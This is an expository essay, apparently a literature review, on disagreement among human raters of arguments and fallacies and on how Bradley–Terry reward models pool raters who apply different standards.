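The linguists agreed most on fallacies that tend to show in the wording, such as dismissing one problem because another is worse. Hasty generalization means drawing a general conclusion from too few cases, so raters have to decide how many cases would be enough. On Reddit comments, kappa for hasty generalization was −0.03, compared with an average of 0.38.

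Most disagreements were about whether a comment contained a fallacy, not which type it contained. One linguist consistently found more fallacies than the other. Yet on a scale from 1 to 5, they were generally confident in their labels (4.53 on average) and felt little need for more context (1.59).

Neither of the two linguists closely matched the assigned labels, with average kappas of 0.57 and 0.46. Yeh and colleagues ask whether the writer, the reader or a third party should decide what a text contains. The writer's intention is a poor guide, because someone who tries to write a bad argument may not succeed. The linguists found 12 comments that looked like fallacies but were valid arguments.

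### Five rounds of discussion

Ramponi and colleagues gave their raters much more opportunity to settle their differences. For the FAINA dataset, two experts marked 20 types of fallacy in 1,440 Italian tweets about migration, climate change and public health. They worked in five rounds of increasing size, from 60 tweets to 720. In each round, they labelled the tweets separately, discussed every difference, corrected their slips and updated the guidelines. They kept any disagreement they considered genuine. The process took about 380 person-hours.

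The researchers measured agreement with gamma, which corrects for chance and can handle passages that overlap or differ in length. Final agreement was 0.62 on where the fallacies were and 0.54 when type was also counted. Gamma and kappa are different measures, so these figures don't show that the Italian raters agreed better than the linguists. Discussion made less difference in later rounds because the raters' separate labels were already closer. Agreement after discussion hardly changed, staying between 0.6 and 0.7 for location and 0.5 and 0.6 for type.

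Ramponi and colleagues conclude that discussion can resolve only part of the variation. This limit is partly due to the study's design, since the raters did not have to resolve their disagreements. A pair required to settle on one answer would have shown higher agreement, though perhaps only because one of them gave way.

The raters also differed in what they marked. The first marked 147 false analogies and the second 92. The first also marked about 60% more straw men (distortions of an opponent's view) and about 60% more oversimplified causes. But the second marked a third more instances of loaded language and 50% more passages as vague, so neither was simply stricter. The first seems to have paid more attention to faults of reasoning and the second to faults of wording, and this difference remained after five rounds of discussion.

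Most of the passages marked in FAINA (63% of 11,064) are loaded language, appeals to emotion, vagueness or name-calling, which concern wording. A tweet can be vague or emotional without containing a bad inference, which is one reason not to treat FAINA's overall figures as a measure of disagreement about reasoning. But of all the types, raters agreed least on cherry picking (0.34), which is a fault of reasoning. To detect it, a rater has to know what evidence the writer left out.

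### Scoring a model against several valid labels

In *MAFALDA*, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) allow a passage to have several correct labels. Five of them relabelled 200 texts from earlier datasets, including LOGIC. They discussed each suspected fallacy and either agreed on a label or recorded several alternatives, with a written explanation for each. In one text, the writer claims that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. This could be false causality, if the last result has nothing to do with the next, or causal oversimplification, if the earlier win helps but other things matter too. A model gets full credit for either answer.

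Of the 203 passages marked in the paper, about three in ten have more than one acceptable label. The paper gives this figure as both 65 passages and 28%, which don't match. For 14 passages, "no fallacy" is one of the acceptable labels.

Scoring a model on these labels takes three steps. The first compares a passage that the model marked with a passage in the reference answers:

score = (length of the overlap / length of the passage) × 1 if the model's label is acceptable, or × 0 if it isn't

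Precision uses the length of the model's passage and averages the best score for each passage the model marked. Recall uses the length of the reference passage and averages the best score for each reference passage, leaving out any for which "no fallacy" is acceptable. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose a text has three reference passages, each 100 characters long.

| Acceptable labels | The model's answer |
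|---|---|
| False causality, or causal oversimplification | Marks exactly this passage as causal oversimplification |
| Appeal to fear, or no fallacy | Marks nothing |
| Personal attack | Marks this passage and 100 more characters as a personal attack |

Precision is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, because half of the model's second passage lies outside the reference. Recall is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, because the passage about fear is optional. F1 is therefore about 0.86. If a majority vote had reduced the first two rows to "false causality" and "appeal to fear", the same answers would have scored 0.25 on precision, 0.33 on recall and 0.29 on F1.

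Accepting either of two labels is fair when both are types of fallacy, because one argument can have two faults. It is harder to justify for "appeal to fear" and "no fallacy", which can't both be right if there is a universal standard. Accepting both avoids penalising a model on a disputed case, but it doesn't show that both verdicts are correct. It also gives full credit to an alternative that only one of the five raters favoured. FAINA's method reveals more about individual raters because it compares a model with each rater's labels separately. It then averages the results, so a model that gives only one set of answers loses points wherever the raters differ.

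Four volunteers also labelled 20 of the MAFALDA texts, which took some of them up to four hours. Measured against the reference answers, their average F1 was 0.75 for detecting a fallacy and 0.19 for identifying its type. Random guessing on the full dataset scored 0.44 and 0.01. When Helwe and colleagues used each volunteer's labels as the reference in turn, the best average for type was 0.14. They take this as evidence that their own labels are better, but their reference accepts several answers, which also makes it easier to match.

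### Five ways to disagree about one comment

In a CoCoLoFa comment on whether abortion should be legal, the writer says "The majority's voice should be the guiding light for lawmakers" and adds "That's what democracy is about." Both linguists saw an appeal to authority, but one called it a fallacy and the other considered it legitimate because the writer was using it to define democracy. Raters could disagree about this comment for at least five reasons.

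Raters might disagree because they use different definitions. FAINA counts an appeal to a group's consensus as an appeal to authority, while CoCoLoFa and MAFALDA have a separate type for appeals to popularity. A rater trained on FAINA's guidelines and one trained on MAFALDA's could label the same comment differently even if they agreed entirely about what is wrong with it. Shared definitions would resolve this disagreement, since it is only about names.

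Some differences between definitions matter more because they concern when people may trust an expert, which is a question about good reasoning. CoCoLoFa's definition of an appeal to authority covers insisting that a claim is true simply because a real expert said so. Its example is the argument that evolution is true because Richard Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist, says it is. That argument would probably pass Walton's critical questions, and MAFALDA's definition covers only authorities whose expertise is doubtful.

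Singh and colleagues used an AI model to write sound arguments with the same schemes as CoCoLoFa's fallacies, then tested a classifier trained on CoCoLoFa's labels. The classifier labelled 58.9% of these arguments as fallacies, compared with 16.6% of the dataset's own comments without fallacies. When sound arguments had a different scheme, it gave them the fallacy label for that scheme 85.9% of the time. Singh and colleagues conclude that the classifier recognises an argument's scheme and not its misuse. This is convincing overall, but for appeals to authority the classifier may partly be applying CoCoLoFa's definition correctly, since under that definition some appeals to genuine experts are fallacies.

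Raters who share definitions may still disagree because some fallacy types overlap. For example, a comment may appeal to the majority and also treat the majority as an authority that lawmakers should follow. Both labels fit, so raters who have to choose one may choose differently. When Helwe and colleagues relabelled their 200 texts, 71.5% kept a label similar to the original or were again judged free of fallacies. They attribute most of the changes to the types they had added, dropped or divided, such as splitting "appeal to emotion" into fear, anger and pity.

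Missing context is another cause of disagreement. The comment would be a relevant answer if someone had asked how a divided parliament should decide on abortion, but it would miss the point if someone had argued that abortion violates a right that no majority can override. The warning "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" may look reasonable to one rater but, as Helwe and colleagues note, like an appeal to fear to another who knows that the virus doesn't spread from surfaces. The linguists said they seldom needed more context, but they may not have noticed when it was missing.

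Raters may read the comment differently even when they can see the full exchange. It could mean that the law should follow public opinion, that abortion is right or wrong because most people think so, or only that democracy means majority rule. The second reading looks like a plain appeal to popularity, and the third is hardly an argument. How to read the comment depends largely on premises that the writer leaves out. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies arguments of this kind, with five raters for each text, and attributes much of their disagreement to genuine differences in interpretation. It treats a vote as a possible mistake mainly when the vote is unusual for that rater.

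Misreadings can also be plain errors. All four of MAFALDA's volunteers gave different labels to a sentence saying that reasonable gun regulations don't lead to the government keeping lists and coming after gun owners. The dataset's makers found no fallacy in it. A hurried reader could easily think the writer is predicting this chain of events, when the writer is denying it.

Finally, the raters might disagree about what counts as a good reason. Suppose both take the comment to mean that lawmakers should follow the majority on abortion because that is how democracy works. One rater thinks a majority's wishes are a good reason for a law, while the other thinks they are no reason at all where individual rights are at stake. Neither more context nor a better list of fallacies would settle this disagreement.

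Even here, the linguists may only disagree about a premise. A rater who rejects the comment's account of democracy can still accept that the conclusion follows from it, and under MAFALDA's guidelines a false premise doesn't make an argument fallacious. Only one linguist explained the verdict, so we can't tell from the labels whether they disagreed about the premise or about whether the conclusion follows.

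### Which causes count against a universal standard

Overlap between fallacy types is a flaw only in the taxonomy. Merging every type into one category called "fallacy" would remove disagreements about which type applies. In CoCoLoFa, however, most of the disagreement would remain, because the linguists' kappa on "no fallacy" was only 0.28. A tidier list of types would therefore help less than the number of competing lists might suggest. Definitions that merely give one fault different names are also a problem only with the taxonomy, but definitions that set different conditions for trusting an expert introduce different standards into the labels, even if every rater follows the instructions perfectly.

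Raters can apply the same universal standard and still disagree, because they may have different information about the context or read the argument differently. The dataset labels the text without recording which reading each rater judged. Some raters may habitually look for the version of an argument that works, while others hold writers to their exact words. If a panel consists mostly of charitable readers, its labels will reflect that habit, and a model trained on them could learn it.

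Only disagreement about the norm counts directly against the idea that raters share a universal standard, and even then one side may be wrong. Disagreements about hasty generalization are harder to classify. If a visitor calls a city unfriendly after meeting four rude waiters, one rater may think four is too few and another may let it pass. They could have different norms, or they could share a norm that is vague about borderline cases. If they share a vague norm, they should still agree on clear cases, such as one rude waiter or four hundred.

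To find out how much of the disagreement concerns norms, researchers would have to hold the other causes fixed. *Flee the Flaw* (2024) uses templates to spell out the faulty reasoning in 400 LOGIC arguments. Two raters who filled in the templates separately could check whether they had interpreted an argument the same way and were judging the same inference. Yeh and colleagues' linguists could have done this with the comment about democracy.

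Singh and colleagues came closer to such a test when they checked their sound arguments. Three people saw each argument with its scheme and the critical question it had to answer, and judged it by rules fixed in advance. They confirmed 67 of 72 arguments as valid and caught six or seven of the eight fallacies that the researchers had hidden among them. Agreement was 0.69 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is more reliable than kappa when one answer is much more common than the others.

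This suggests that people agree fairly well once they know which inference to judge and what to ask about it. But the AI model wrote the arguments to answer the critical question, so borderline cases were probably rarer than in real debates. The researchers also supplied the norm, so a rater who thinks nobody should accept a claim on an expert's word alone could still confirm that the expert was qualified and mark the argument as valid.

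## Whether experts with a detailed rubric converge

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed rubric (instructions that define each score) for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, and experts used it to rate arguments about philosophy, politics, decision theory and the risks of AI. This was a harder task than the one Singh and colleagues set, because specialists still dispute the conclusions in these subjects. The experts' scores differed at first, but most of the large differences shrank when the experts discussed them. Whether this is evidence of a universal standard depends on why the experts changed their scores and how alike they were to begin with.

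### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues are interested in questions that have no known answer and no accepted method for settling them, but on which people can still make progress by arguing. They claim that arguments about such questions are easier to judge than the conclusions, and that people disagree about them less. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most welfare. Bob could object that many people's moral intuitions depend on more than consequences, or that the theory breaks down when amounts of welfare are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism could still agree that both objections are sensible and that the first is more central. They could also agree that the second is nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her theory to finite cases.

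The evidence that experts converge is mostly informal. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet textbooks teach arguments that both sides consider important. A sceptic could answer that two philosophers may both call an objection important while disagreeing about whether it succeeds.

Raters in the dataset make the harder judgment of how far an objection succeeds. The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts, called positions, and AI models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated 946 of them, Caspar Oesterheld rated 211, and four other people rated between 25 and 130 each. Raters gave each critique seven scores from 0 to 1, and rating a short one took 5 to 15 minutes.

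| Score | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique's own claims are true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to any argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
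| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength have numerical meanings. Suppose someone's position is that Z is true if either X or Y is, and that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true. Z then has a 75% chance. If X were false, the chance of Z would fall to 50%, a third lower, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only half refutes X, its strength is 0.5. The product of centrality and strength, 1/6, is the share of the position that the critique refutes and the starting point for the overall score.

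Raters estimate this share by imagining someone who found the position compelling and had not thought of any objections, then asking how much that person's confidence should fall. This is a question about acceptability, in Govier's sense. It avoids the problem Ann and Ben had, because these raters all imagine the same starting point.

### The argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One argument is meant to derive a statement about what ought to be from statements about what is, which many philosophers consider impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Both premises look purely factual, and it follows from them that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

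One critique says that the first premise already contains an "ought". Cooper and Oesterheld gave this critique an overall score of 0, and Linh Chi Nguyen gave it 0.05. The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks nobody has moral duties could accept it. Another critique finds the "ought" in the second premise. For the argument to work, that premise has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. The same three raters gave this critique 1, 0.95 and 1.

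All three raters gave both critiques the maximum score for centrality, since either would refute the argument if it were right. The mistake in the first critique is easy to miss, and Claude Opus 4, an AI model, gave that critique 0.9. No rule in the rubric specifies which premise contains the "ought", so the raters must have relied on a shared understanding of the logic. In most philosophical arguments, the logic gives raters less to rely on.

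### Measuring the distance between two raters

Cooper and colleagues compare two sets of ratings with a loss, a number that is 0 when the ratings are identical and 1 when they are as far apart as possible. It is a weighted sum of the differences between the scores, ignoring whether each difference is positive or negative:

loss = 0.5 × difference in overall score + 0.2 × difference in (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × difference in clarity + 0.1 × difference in correctness + 0.05 × difference in dead weight + 0.05 × difference in single issue

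If the rater used as the reference scored the critique below 0.5 for clarity, the loss is just the average of the differences in overall score and clarity, because someone who can't tell what a critique means can't judge its strength well.

The formula multiplies centrality by strength because raters often divide the two differently. For a critique of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, Cooper gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Lukas Finnveden gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are almost the same, at 0.34 and 0.32.

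In another example, the position is that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique is that someone born without legs and someone whose government removed their legs at birth live under the same constraint, so it would be odd to say that only one of them is free to walk.

| | Cooper | Oesterheld | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
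|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.215 |
| Centrality × strength | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.2 | 0.106 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.014 |
| Correctness | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.000 |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.000 |
| Loss | | | | | 0.396 |

This disagreement is unusually large. The average loss between Oesterheld's ratings and Cooper's first ratings was 0.139 across the 209 critiques they both rated. For the other two raters with more than 100 ratings, Nguyen and Alexander Kastner, it was 0.151 and 0.159.

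### Ratings before and after discussion

To find out how far discussion could reduce these differences, Cooper and colleagues randomly chose 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23, without seeing each other's ratings. The raters then spent seven to eight hours over two meetings, and some more time in writing, discussing and revising their scores. Their instructions were to change a score only because of a point about the critique or the position, not because others disagreed.

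The table shows how far each set of ratings was, on average, from the mean of everyone's final ratings. GPT-5 was the best of the AI models tested.

| | All 52 critiques | Critiques that everyone rated |
|---|---|---|
| Raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

The final figures slightly understate the raters' disagreement, because the mean includes each person's own scores. If three of four raters give a critique the same score and the fourth scores it 0.4 higher, the fourth is only 0.3 from the mean.

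Unlike kappa and alpha, the loss also doesn't correct for chance agreement. The average overall score in the dataset is a little above 0.3, so raters who gave nearly every critique a low score would often be close together. When Cooper and colleagues measured models by their squared error on the overall score, only a few leading models did better than giving every critique the average score. The gap between GPT-5 and the human raters is therefore more informative than the raters' figures alone. The raters' figures also can't be compared with the experts' alpha of 0.44 on the Dagstuhl arguments.

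A second measure is closer to what a preference label records. It compares pairs of critiques of the same position and adds a loss only when two sets of ratings put a pair in opposite orders. The loss is larger when the reference scores are further apart. The raters' first scores had losses of 0.007 to 0.024 against the final average, compared with 0.068 for GPT-5. So the experts seem to have ranked the critiques in much the same order before discussing them. However, the margin of error on GPT-5's loss was as large as the loss itself, and Cooper and colleagues advise taking these results "with a large pinch of salt".

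### The disagreements that remained

By the end, all the raters were within 0.3 of each other on the vast majority of critiques about which they had at first disagreed widely, but three large disagreements remained.

In one disagreement, the raters read a text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible. Another concerned the critique about people without legs, which depends on an intuition. Cooper gave it 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. Under the rubric, raters judge claims about what is intuitive by combining their own reaction with a guess about what the average person would find intuitive. A survey could settle what the average person finds intuitive, but the raters' own reactions could still differ.

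The third disagreement was over a critique of a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners should not override it. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about how far the objection was "priced in", meaning that anyone who proposed such a policy would already know about the objection and have accepted the drawback. But the critique also sets autonomy against equality. In Bench-Capon's model, an audience that ranks equality higher could accept the critique's premise and still support the policy, so part of the gap may reflect how the raters rank those values.

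Cooper and colleagues found that differences of interpretation caused much more disagreement across the dataset than differences of intuition. For example, raters disagreed about what a position was meant to establish and how much credit to give a vague critique that pointed towards a good objection. AI models sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident, then showed in the next sentence that they hadn't understood it.

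As with fallacies, raters can differ in interpretation and still share a standard, but some of the differences that Cooper and colleagues attribute to interpretation are about the audience. For example, one position says that choosing an embryo because the child will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find these views attractive at first, but specialists know of serious objections to them. Raters who judged the critique by its appeal to someone new to the subject would score it higher than those who judged it as specialists. The raters tried to balance these two approaches, but didn't always agree on the right balance.

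Raters also found it hard to justify precise scores between about 0.2 and 0.8. When two raters differed by less than 0.3 in this range, they sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason, whereas the difference between a score of 0.01 and one of 0.1 usually had a clear cause. This is consistent with a shared standard that is vague about middling cases.

### Whether convergence is evidence of a universal standard

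The best evidence for a shared standard is that the raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. Dutch students studied by van Eemeren and colleagues tended to find an attack less reasonable when they agreed with the view it attacked. The raters here avoided that bias at least once, but a single case doesn't show how often they did. Researchers could find out by asking raters beforehand how likely they think each conclusion is to be true, then checking whether those answers predict their scores.

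Some of the convergence among raters did not depend on discussion. Cooper rechecked most of her scores before she saw anyone else's, and her average distance from the final mean fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Some of that fall occurred because the mean includes her own later ratings. She could also consult ratings from the best AI judges, but these seemed to help much less than rechecking. Even so, much of her original distance from the group apparently came from mistakes she could find on her own.

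Discussion can also make people agree for bad reasons. Someone who is outnumbered may give in and sincerely believe that an argument persuaded them, whatever the instructions say. If the whole group had deferred to one person, that person's first ratings should have been very close to the final mean. On the full set, the closest first ratings were 0.081 from that mean, further than anyone's final ratings. On the critiques that everyone rated, one person's first ratings were only 0.064 away, about as close as the most distant final ratings. That person may have been unusually influential, or may just have been right more often. Discussion doesn't always produce agreement, though. FAINA's two experts were free to keep genuine disagreements, and many of theirs lasted through five rounds of discussion.

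The raters also had a lot in common. Four of the six, including the two most prolific, are authors of the paper, and in 2026 all four worked at Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety. They wrote some of the material themselves. The rating screen hid each critique's source, but Cooper and colleagues say it was often obvious when a model had written one. Models' critiques were disproportionately weak, and the researchers' long critiques were almost always strong. Raters who recognised the source could therefore have agreed more than they would have by judging the reasoning alone.

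The rubric also contains norms. A critique gets no credit for strength if it only reports that most philosophers reject a view. A critique that refutes only one of a position's two equally plausible readings should receive a very low score. Both rules are defensible, but a rater who trusts expert opinion more could reject the first, and a rater who holds writers responsible for their own ambiguity could reject the second. The linguists who disagreed about fallacies had no such rules for deciding how charitably to read a comment. Some of the experts' agreement therefore comes from having accepted the same rules in advance. The rules can't explain all of it, because raters still have to work out whether an objection succeeds, as the example of Aunt Dahlia shows.

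Cooper and colleagues accept that choosing different raters might have changed their results, including the finding that intuitions mattered less than interpretation. They also did not have the raters score the conclusions in the same way, so the test shows that agreement about arguments was high, but not how much higher it was than agreement about conclusions. Some critiques can't be judged separately from a conclusion. For example, if a position depends on God's existence and a critique simply denies that God exists, rating the critique's strength is close to judging whether God exists.

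A stronger test would give the same critiques and rubric to a second group with a different education and outlook, and have the two groups discuss them separately. If the groups share a standard, their final scores should be similar. If scores converge within each group but differ between them, discussion has only made each group's own standard clearer.

### Judges of competitive debates

Debate judges are another group of trained raters, and they apply a different standard. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) contains 256 speeches from 32 university-style debates, with the judges' official scores. In each debate, two teams argue for the motion and two against. They have 15 minutes to prepare and no internet, so speakers rely mostly on principles and plausible scenarios.

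The judging manual requires judges to assess the debate as "ordinary intelligent voters" or "informed global citizens" and to discount highly specialised ideas unless the speaker explains them clearly. Each judge has to imagine a reasonable member of the public, which is close to Perelman's universal audience. Cooper's raters instead use their own knowledge and have to check a critique's mathematical claims where practical. An objection to utilitarianism based on infinite welfare could be strong under Cooper and colleagues' rubric but earn little credit from a debate judge if the speaker didn't explain it clearly enough for a voter to understand.

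DebateBench gives each speech one official score, so users can't see how far individual judges differed. The scores also vary little, with an average of 80.25 and a standard deviation of 2.69 on a scale from 50 to 100. If they roughly follow a bell curve, someone who gave every speech 80 without listening would be within five points of the official score about 94% of the time. The three AI models that Tiwari and colleagues tested were that close about 70% of the time. Debate judges could therefore give very similar scores even if they shared little more than the habit of scoring near 80. Similar rankings of the speeches would be better evidence of a shared standard.

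Cooper and colleagues took 18 of their positions from DebateBench. If experienced debate judges rated the critiques of these positions under both sets of instructions, researchers could separate the effect of the rubric from that of the people using it.

### One rater as the reference

Other researchers have begun to use the ratings to measure models. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained language models to avoid large gambles with money and other resources. To check whether the training had harmed the models' judgment of arguments, they compared two of the models' ratings of 747 critiques with those of a single reference rater. That rater must be Cooper, since the other raters together had supplied fewer than 747 ratings. The models' losses were 0.355 and 0.318 before training, and neither changed by more than the margin of error afterward.

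One consistent rater is enough to detect whether training changed a model a lot. These models' ratings were also much further from Cooper's than the other experts' ratings were, so differences between the experts' standards probably explain little of the models' losses. The choice of reference rater matters more for a model that performs nearly as well as the experts. For example, a model that rated the critique about people without legs exactly as Oesterheld did would have a loss of 0.396 on it, even though three of the four experts gave that critique similar overall scores and only Cooper's differed.

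The dataset, which its makers call LMCA, is now larger. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,461 critiques, all but 16 of which Cooper rated. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes LMCA results, a model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Averaging should make the result depend less on one person. But with 2,140 ratings in total, at most 679 critiques can have more than one rating, so for more than half of them the "average" is one expert's rating.

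Models have improved since GPT-5. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the Conceptual Reasoning Index with 73.6 out of 100. LMCA makes up 60% of that index, and the rest comes from tests of consistency and decision theory, so the score only partly measures agreement with the raters. On LMCA, Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with the best possible judgment would score about 85, because human ratings are noisy. They expect models to start approaching that limit within about a year. Some of what they treat as noise may be one rater's lasting outlook. A model that learned it might score above 85 by imitating Cooper more closely, without judging arguments any better.

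## What a reward model learns when raters apply different standards

Most of the LMCA ratings come from one person, but reward models usually learn from many raters, and developers rarely include who gave which label in the training data. Even if the raters applied different standards, the reward model must give each text a single score. The resulting ranking may match none of the raters' standards, and parts of it may not come from the raters.

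### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Gienapp and colleagues used to rank arguments. In their version, each argument has a positive score. The reward, r, is the natural logarithm of that score, and the probability that a rater prefers argument A to argument B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

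If two arguments have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If their rewards differ by 1, the probability that the rater prefers the higher-reward argument is 73%, and if they differ by 3, it is 95%. For each label, the reward model's error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The error is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and about 2.3 if it was 10%. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total error.

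Only the gaps between rewards matter, since adding 5 to every reward would leave all the probabilities unchanged. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that the data provide no basis for the gap between two texts unless comparisons connect them, directly or through other texts. In UKPConvArg1, raters only compared arguments on the same side of the same question, so the labels can't show whether a good argument about one topic deserves a higher reward than a good argument about another.

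### Three panels with the same fitted reward

If a panel prefers argument A to argument B in 70% of comparisons, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. At least three kinds of panel could produce that gap.

| Panel | Share choosing A | Fitted gap | Chance that a rater gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of raters always choose A and 30% always choose B | 70% | 0.85 | 100% |
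| Every rater chooses A 70% of the time | 70% | 0.85 | 58% |
| 40% always choose A, and 60% have no preference and toss a coin | 70% | 0.85 | 70% |

The first panel contains two standards. The second looks as it would if all raters shared one standard but applied it unreliably. In the third, most raters see no difference between the arguments but have to pick one. A reward model trained on any of these panels learns the same reward gap between the arguments. This is called the identification problem, because the data fit several explanations equally well. Recruiting more raters of the same kinds would only make the 70% estimate more precise.

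Asking each rater the same question twice would distinguish the three panels, as the last column shows. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make the second panel look like the first. Researchers could avoid this by recording who gave each label and using new pairs of the same kind. For example, if A tells a moving story and B gives statistics, raters in the first panel who chose B should choose the statistics again when shown a new story and new figures. In the second panel, a rater's first choice wouldn't help predict the next one.

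Letting raters answer "no preference" would reveal the third panel, because 60% of its raters would choose that answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when pairwise comparisons can show whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people or indifference hidden by a forced choice. Rankings would also help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying the types of rater in a mixed pool requires rankings of at least three responses, because anonymous votes on separate pairs don't show which preferences occur together in the same person.

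### Pooling as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. They proved that when raters compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks texts by their Borda count, a score borrowed from voting. A text's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

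Suppose raters judge three arguments for the same conclusion. X is a moving story, Y combines a shorter story with survey figures, and Z gives only the figures. Sixty percent of the raters look for arguments that would move an audience, so they rank the three X, Y, Z. The other forty percent look for evidence and rank the arguments Y, Z, X.

| Argument | Wins against the other two | Average | Fitted reward |
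|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 60% | 0 |
| Y | 40% against X, 100% against Z | 70% | 0.31 |
| Z | 40% against X, 0% against Y | 20% | −1.24 |

Y gets the highest reward although 60% of the raters prefer X to Y. The model predicts from these rewards that Y would beat X in 58% of comparisons, but Y actually wins 40%. The prediction is wrong because a single list of rewards can't reproduce all three results. The best fit instead makes each argument's total number of predicted wins equal its actual number, so the argument that wins most often gets the highest reward.

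The model's ranking is Y, X, Z, which no rater gave. So a reward model trained on raters with different standards can learn a standard that none of them uses.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head, as X does here. Whether that is a fault depends on the developer's purpose. Everyone ranks Y first or second, while 40% rank X last, so a developer who wants arguments for a mixed audience might choose Y. But choosing Y gives some weight to each standard, and the developer may not know that training has done this.

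The reward model's ranking also depends on which arguments the raters see. Without Z, X would get a higher reward than Y because most raters prefer it. Every rater thinks Z is worse than Y, yet including Z puts Y ahead of X. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar example with two groups of equal size. A developer who adds weak arguments to a dataset can therefore change how the model ranks the strong ones, even if every rater's preferences stay the same.

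Raters who understood this could manipulate the result. If the 60% who prefer X falsely claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 40% and Z's would rise to 50%, leaving X with the highest average. Hired raters have little reason to do this, but the risk is more realistic when a company trains on votes from its own users.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every text, the learned rewards still rank texts by raters' average valuations. Carelessness might affect all arguments in roughly this way, but different standards usually won't, because they raise the value of some arguments and lower that of others.

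### Strength of preference

A vote for one argument over another doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers it. In a second example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 90% of people value one response at 0.5 and another at 1. The other 10% also value the first response at 0.5 but find the second offensive and value it at −10. The first response averages 0.5 and the second −0.1. But if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the second response wins about 56% of the comparisons, so a reward model would score it higher.

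Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons with hidden context, however many there are. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how many times each person would have to compare the same two texts to solve this problem. Repetition shows how strong a preference is, since someone who picks a text 60% of the time prefers it mildly and someone who picks it 99% of the time prefers it strongly. Estimating each person's preference and averaging the estimates can require repetitions that grow with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average value that the ranking has to detect. With better methods, the number grows only with log(1/Δ). Reducing Δ from 0.1 to 0.01 would multiply the first number by about 100 and the second by about 2.

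Existing data include too few votes per user even for this. Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. It has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user on average. Their method also assumes that each repetition is independent of the last, which wouldn't be true for raters who remember their earlier answers.

It isn't obvious that strength of preference should count when raters judge arguments. Someone who detests an argument is not necessarily a better judge of it than someone who mildly approves. If labels are supposed to measure a universal standard, the average strength of raters' feelings is the wrong target. Losing information about how strongly raters feel matters more when the aim is to please or help a varied group of people.

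### Two sets of instructions in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a dataset of chatbot conversations whose raters had followed different instructions. Raters chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, without indicating which instruction had produced each label.

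They then gave each reward model pairs of responses, one safe and one unsafe, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. They also checked how often each model agreed with raters about which of two responses to ordinary questions was more helpful.

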